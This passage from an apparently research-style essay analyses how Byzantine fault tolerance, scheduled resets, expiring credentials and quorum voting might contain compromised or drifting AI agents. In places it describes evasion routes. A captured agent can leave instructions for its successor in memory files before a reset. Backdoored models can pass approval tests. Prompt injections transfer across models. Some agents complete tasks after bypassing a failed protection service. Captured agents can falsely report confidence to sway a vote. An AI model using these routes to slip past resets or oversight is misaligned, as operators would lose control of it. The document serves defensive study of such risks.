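Long observations of real agents would be more direct evidence, but few exist. The survey *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, and treats that figure as only an order of magnitude. *Agent Drift* (2026) also uses simulation to estimate that drift could affect nearly half of long-running agents. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a real agent that its developer deployed for 23 days, but one agent can't establish a failure rate.

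Longer trials would also need a way to decide when an agent has become faulty. Schneider defines a component as faulty once its behaviour departs from its specification. That definition is easy to apply to a replica that should return the same answer as its neighbours, but harder to apply to an agent with a broad goal, which has to adapt its plans. A military planning agent that changes its priorities may be responding correctly to new intelligence or misreading its commander's intent. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers have no accepted criterion for telling the two apart.

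## Could an AI system be given a limit on compromise per window?

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running an AI system much as Castro and Liskov run a file service. To tolerate f faulty modules, 3f + 1 AI modules receive the same input and vote on what to do. The modules should differ in design and training data so that they don't all make the same mistakes. A supervisor restarts any module that the others keep outvoting, and the restarted module gets the current state from the rest.

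They describe an architecture and report no experiments. Their recovery is also purely reactive, so it would miss a captured module that lies in wait. A limit on compromise per window therefore needs scheduled resets too. Proactive recovery has six requirements, and each has a counterpart in an AI agent:

| Requirement | Counterpart in an AI agent | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A verified clean copy | Comparing digests of the weights, instructions and tools with approved values | Established for ordinary software |
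| A reset from outside the component | A separate program that ends the session on a timer | In use, but to improve performance |
| Erasure | A new session with an empty context | Easy to do, but it erases only the context |
| Expiring credentials | Keys that a separate service issues for one session | Established for ordinary software |
| A check on restored data | Comparing an agent's notes with those of other agents | Proposed |
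| A vote | Counting approvals of one proposed action | Tested, with mixed results |

### Resetting a single agent

An operator who runs a model on their own machines can compute a digest of the weights and compare it with the approved one, as Rodrigues and Liskov's configuration manager does with a disk. An operator who rents a model over the internet has to trust the provider to report changes. A matching digest shows only that the weights are the approved ones. If training left a fault in them, every reset brings it back. The fault may be an unintended bad habit or a backdoor, which *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) lists among eight classes of attack on agents. A backdoor stays inactive until a trigger appears, so a model that has one can pass its tests before approval.

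Resets from outside are already in use. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that works for tens of hours while a separate program ends its session every hour to improve performance. Even with summaries of old context, the agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Hourly resets helped.

This arrangement wouldn't stop an attacker. Five minutes before each reset, the program warns the agent and prompts it to update its memory files, which the next session can read. A compromised agent could use that time to write instructions for its successor in those files.

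In *AgentRewind* (2026), the agent itself decides when to return to an earlier checkpoint. This helps when the agent has noticed a mistake, but a compromised agent has no reason to go back. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) requires that drift never influence the module that repairs it, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead the repair module. Proactive recovery likewise requires a trusted base that the compromised system can't influence. A timer meets this requirement easily because it reads no text, but a language model has to read the suspect text to diagnose the fault.

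A new session erases the context but not the agent's files, settings or sent messages. AgentRewind tracks the changes that tools make to a controlled environment and restores the environment together with the context. This can undo a change to a file, but it can't recall an email. It also gives the restored agent a memory of the abandoned attempt, which may stop it from repeating a mistake. If the agent was compromised, that memory could carry the attacker's text across the reset.

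Resets also discard useful knowledge. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) used paired runs to test the effect of refreshing an agent's view of its surroundings during a task. Refreshing helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and a method for choosing when to refresh raised the success rate by 3 percentage points over 300 runs. A security reset can't be timed selectively like this, because an attacker who could influence the choice could postpone the reset.

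Of the defenses used in replicated services, expiring credentials carry over most directly to AI systems. If a separate service issues keys that expire with the session, a thief who copied them loses access at the next reset. But the operator also has to find any accounts, keys or scheduled tasks that the agent created, since these don't expire with the session.

An agent may drop a safeguard while recovering from a fault. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) studies agents that work around a failed protection service and finish the job unprotected. Its remedy, ARGUS, carries the security requirements over to the new plan and checks them again when a sensitive action takes effect. In the test runs that enforced these checks, ARGUS prevented every observed loss of protection.

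Many other safeguards have had no such test. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 452 safeguards and 660 claims that a particular safeguard addresses a particular attack. Only 278 of those claims came with a direct assessment, and strong protection was uncommon.

### Memory that has to survive the reset

An agent that forgot everything at each reset would be easy to clean but not very useful, so some of its notes have to carry over. Agents can't compare digests of their notes, as replicas do with their data, because two agents that have learned the same lesson will probably write it down in different words. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) proposes comparing the meaning instead, and counting two agents as consistent if their beliefs lie within a set distance of each other.

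Any such tolerance allows slow drift. Suppose an agent's notes contain a refund limit of $50, and the check at each daily reset accepts changes of up to 1 per cent. If the limit rises by 1 per cent a day, the notes pass every check, and after a year the agent can refund about $1,890. Comparing the notes with the original version would catch this, but it would also reject much of what the agent has legitimately learned. Comparing them with other agents' notes doesn't help if all the agents learn from the same customers and drift together.

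The operator can avoid part of the problem by keeping rules out of the agent's memory. A refund limit can go in read-only instructions or in the payment software, so the agent can revise only its facts and working methods. But the methods can drift too, and are harder to write down as fixed rules.

### Comparing answers that never match exactly

A client can count matching replies from replicas, but two language-model agents may express the same decision in different words, and the same model can answer the same question differently on two runs.

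*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) tried to use a learned test of meaning to decide whether a group of agents agreed well enough to act. The test represents each agent's explanation as a direction, and a small angle between two directions indicates similar meanings. The test allowed an angle of at most 0.65 radians, but the 90th-percentile angle for honest agents' explanations was 0.992. A filter strict enough to exclude dishonest explanations would also exclude many honest ones. The paper also proves that, for the same guarantees, the test never lets the group settle a case that a simple count of verdicts would leave open.

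Counting verdicts works if the agents all judge the same proposal. deVadoss and Artzt suggest either reducing the possible outputs to a short list of commands or letting one module propose an action for the others to check. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) develops the second option. Every agent receives the same proposed action, description of the system's state and evidence, and returns a signed approval, rejection or abstention. The action goes ahead if enough agents approve. The signatures cover a digest of the proposal, so nobody has to decide whether two approvals mean the same thing.

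### Seven agents and two captures

Suppose seven agents vote in this way and tolerate two captures. An attacker has a 1 per cent chance per day of capturing each agent, independently of the others, and a reset always removes the attacker. All seven reset together, so the formula for cleaning replicas applies.

With daily resets, the attacker has to capture three agents in one day. There are 35 ways to choose three agents out of seven, and each trio has a one-in-a-million chance of being captured on a given day, so the attacker's chance of success is about 0.0034 per cent a day and 1.2 per cent a year. With resets every 30 days, each agent has a 26 per cent chance of being captured before the next reset. The chance of at least three being captured in the same window is then 27 per cent, or 98 per cent over a year.

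The attacker may also be able to compromise all seven agents at once, for example through a flaw in a model they share. If the chance of this is 0.1 per cent a day, the chance of it happening within a year is 31 per cent, whatever the recovery schedule.

| Resets | Yearly chance of three or more captures, independent captures only | With the shared event as well |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1.2% | 31% |
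| Weekly | 37% | 56% |
| Every 30 days | 98% | 98% |

With daily resets, the group would outvote nearly all of the roughly 26 individual captures expected each year, and the shared event would account for almost all the remaining risk. To reduce that event's yearly chance to 1.2 per cent as well, the operator would have to make it about 30 times rarer, so that it happened about once in 80 years.

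Adding more agents doesn't protect against a shared cause of failure. He and Yu prove that if one cause makes enough copies of a model approve the same bad action, the chance of a bad decision is at least the chance of that cause, however many copies the operator adds.

The calculation relies on an analogy with replicas, and its rates are invented. The real risk may be higher, because an agent that has to revisit the same malicious web page for its task may be compromised again within minutes of a reset.

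### Do different models fail separately?

deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a car with five modules. Four take an object on the road for a harmless plastic bag, one takes it for a person, and the car drives on. They present this as the vote correcting one module's error, but the car would also drive on if the four were wrong. The vote is useful only if the modules seldom make the same mistake.

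Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

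Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated such overlaps into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, their votes are worth

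k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With r = 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.2 votes and seven would be worth 2.1. No number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/r, or about 2.6. Many of the items were ones on which people disagree, so the models may overlap less on clear-cut questions.

Other tasks give similar results. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models' votes were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

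Majority voting still helps when the models write programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-launch program. They used coding agents instead of people, and 48 versions passed a first screening. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed.

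Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the vote achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

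These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Both programming studies compare the vote with an average single program. Kohli compares it with the best single judge, which did about as well as the panel or better. The study of Colombian law also compares it with the best model, which was right 90.5 per cent of the time, against 84.3 per cent for a vote among 15 models. The comparison with an average model is more relevant to fault tolerance, because an attacker may capture the best one. An operator concerned only with errors could use the best model alone.

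Choosing dissimilar models reduces the overlap. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similar 38 models are by testing how well their answers to open-ended questions compress together, since answers with shared patterns compress better. They corrected for similarities in which characters the answers contain, then compared this measure with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. The most dissimilar pairs had about half as much excess overlap in their wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 means chance). Differences in the meaning of the answers didn't predict the overlap in this way. The study is observational, and it didn't test whether a group of dissimilar models votes better.

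All of these figures concern honest mistakes. There is less evidence on captures, but it supports the same conclusion. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads. Injections that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked the other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average. Those that hijacked DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, succeeded on the others 39.1 per cent of the time. Suppose an injection captured one of seven different agents, and each of the other six was independently vulnerable to it. Even at the lower rate, it would capture at least two more about three times in four.

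Voting itself exposes the agents to this risk, because they have to judge the same evidence, and if it contains an injection, every voter reads it. Giving each agent different evidence would reduce the exposure, but their votes would then concern different cases, and He and Yu's protocol doesn't count such votes together.

### When honest agents approve a bad action

He and Yu call an agent honest if it follows the voting protocol, even when its judgement is wrong. In their example, several agents check a request to give a software account write access to a live system. Each agent receives the same evidence, replies on time and signs only one verdict, and enough of them approve the request for it to pass. Byzantine agreement has worked as intended, but the decision is wrong because the change breaks a rule that keeps two parts of the system separate.

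They prove that no rule that only counts votes can prevent this. The same votes could occur whether the action was good or bad, so the rule would accept both. The system needs something more, such as a reliable external check or a known limit on how many honest agents will approve the same bad action.

They develop the second of these. Let N be the number of agents and q the number of approvals an action needs. Up to f agents are captured. Up to e honest agents may approve the same bad action, and up to u honest agents may fail to approve a good one, for example because they time out or misjudge it. The limits e and u hold only with a chosen probability. The group then needs to satisfy three conditions:

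- q > f + e, so that a bad action can't get enough approvals
- 2q − N > f, so that two conflicting actions can't both pass
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good action can pass even if the captured agents don't vote

With seven agents, two of them captured, the second condition requires at least five approvals and the third allows at most 5 − u, so q must be 5 and u must be 0. The group can withstand two honest agents wrongly approving an action, but not three. If the captured agents refuse to vote, one honest agent can block a good action by abstaining. Allowing for one such abstention requires nine agents and six approvals.

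To estimate e and u, He and Yu would test the whole group on tasks with known answers. The results would expire, typically after 30 days, and the operator would discard them immediately if a model, tool or source of evidence changed. Using agents with different suppliers or instructions counts as an improvement in the formulas only if the tests show that it lowers e or u. He and Yu acknowledge that an average over typical tasks can mislead, because an attacker who knows the agents' weaknesses will choose tasks they fail.

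Their theorems also assume that the attacker's choice of agents is fixed, so they don't cover a mobile adversary. An extension would have to ensure that no decision combines approvals from agents that the attacker captured in different windows. Castro and Liskov did this for replicas by making messages expire.

### Tests with dishonest agents

Some researchers have tested voting among agents after deliberately making some of them faulty. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) weights each agent's answer by a measure of the agent's confidence, and reports good results when 85.7 per cent of the agents are faulty, far above the usual limit of one third.

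*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that such weighting assumes faulty agents are honest about their reliability. An agent controlled by an attacker could report complete confidence in a false answer. The 85.7 per cent figure is therefore better evidence about agents that are merely wrong than about agents an attacker controls. The paper instead uses the older methods for agreeing on numbers, and designs the network between agents to limit the influence of any that an attacker controls.

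In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) has worker agents answer at the same time and separate evaluator agents score every answer. The system then combines the scores by a method that resists false ones. It doesn't rely on a leader, which matters because each failed round requires another slow set of model calls. In Jo's experiments, the system tolerated Byzantine agents and chose better answers. But the evaluators are language models too, so Kohli's finding about judges probably applies to them.

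In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups with a controlled share of Byzantine agents had to settle on a value that an honest agent had proposed at the start. They usually failed by reaching no decision, and rarely by settling on an invalid value. He and Yu's u has to cover failures to decide, and a group of seven has no margin for them. He and Yu propose that the system do nothing or refer the case to a person when too few agents approve, so a group that often fails to decide can't run unattended for long.
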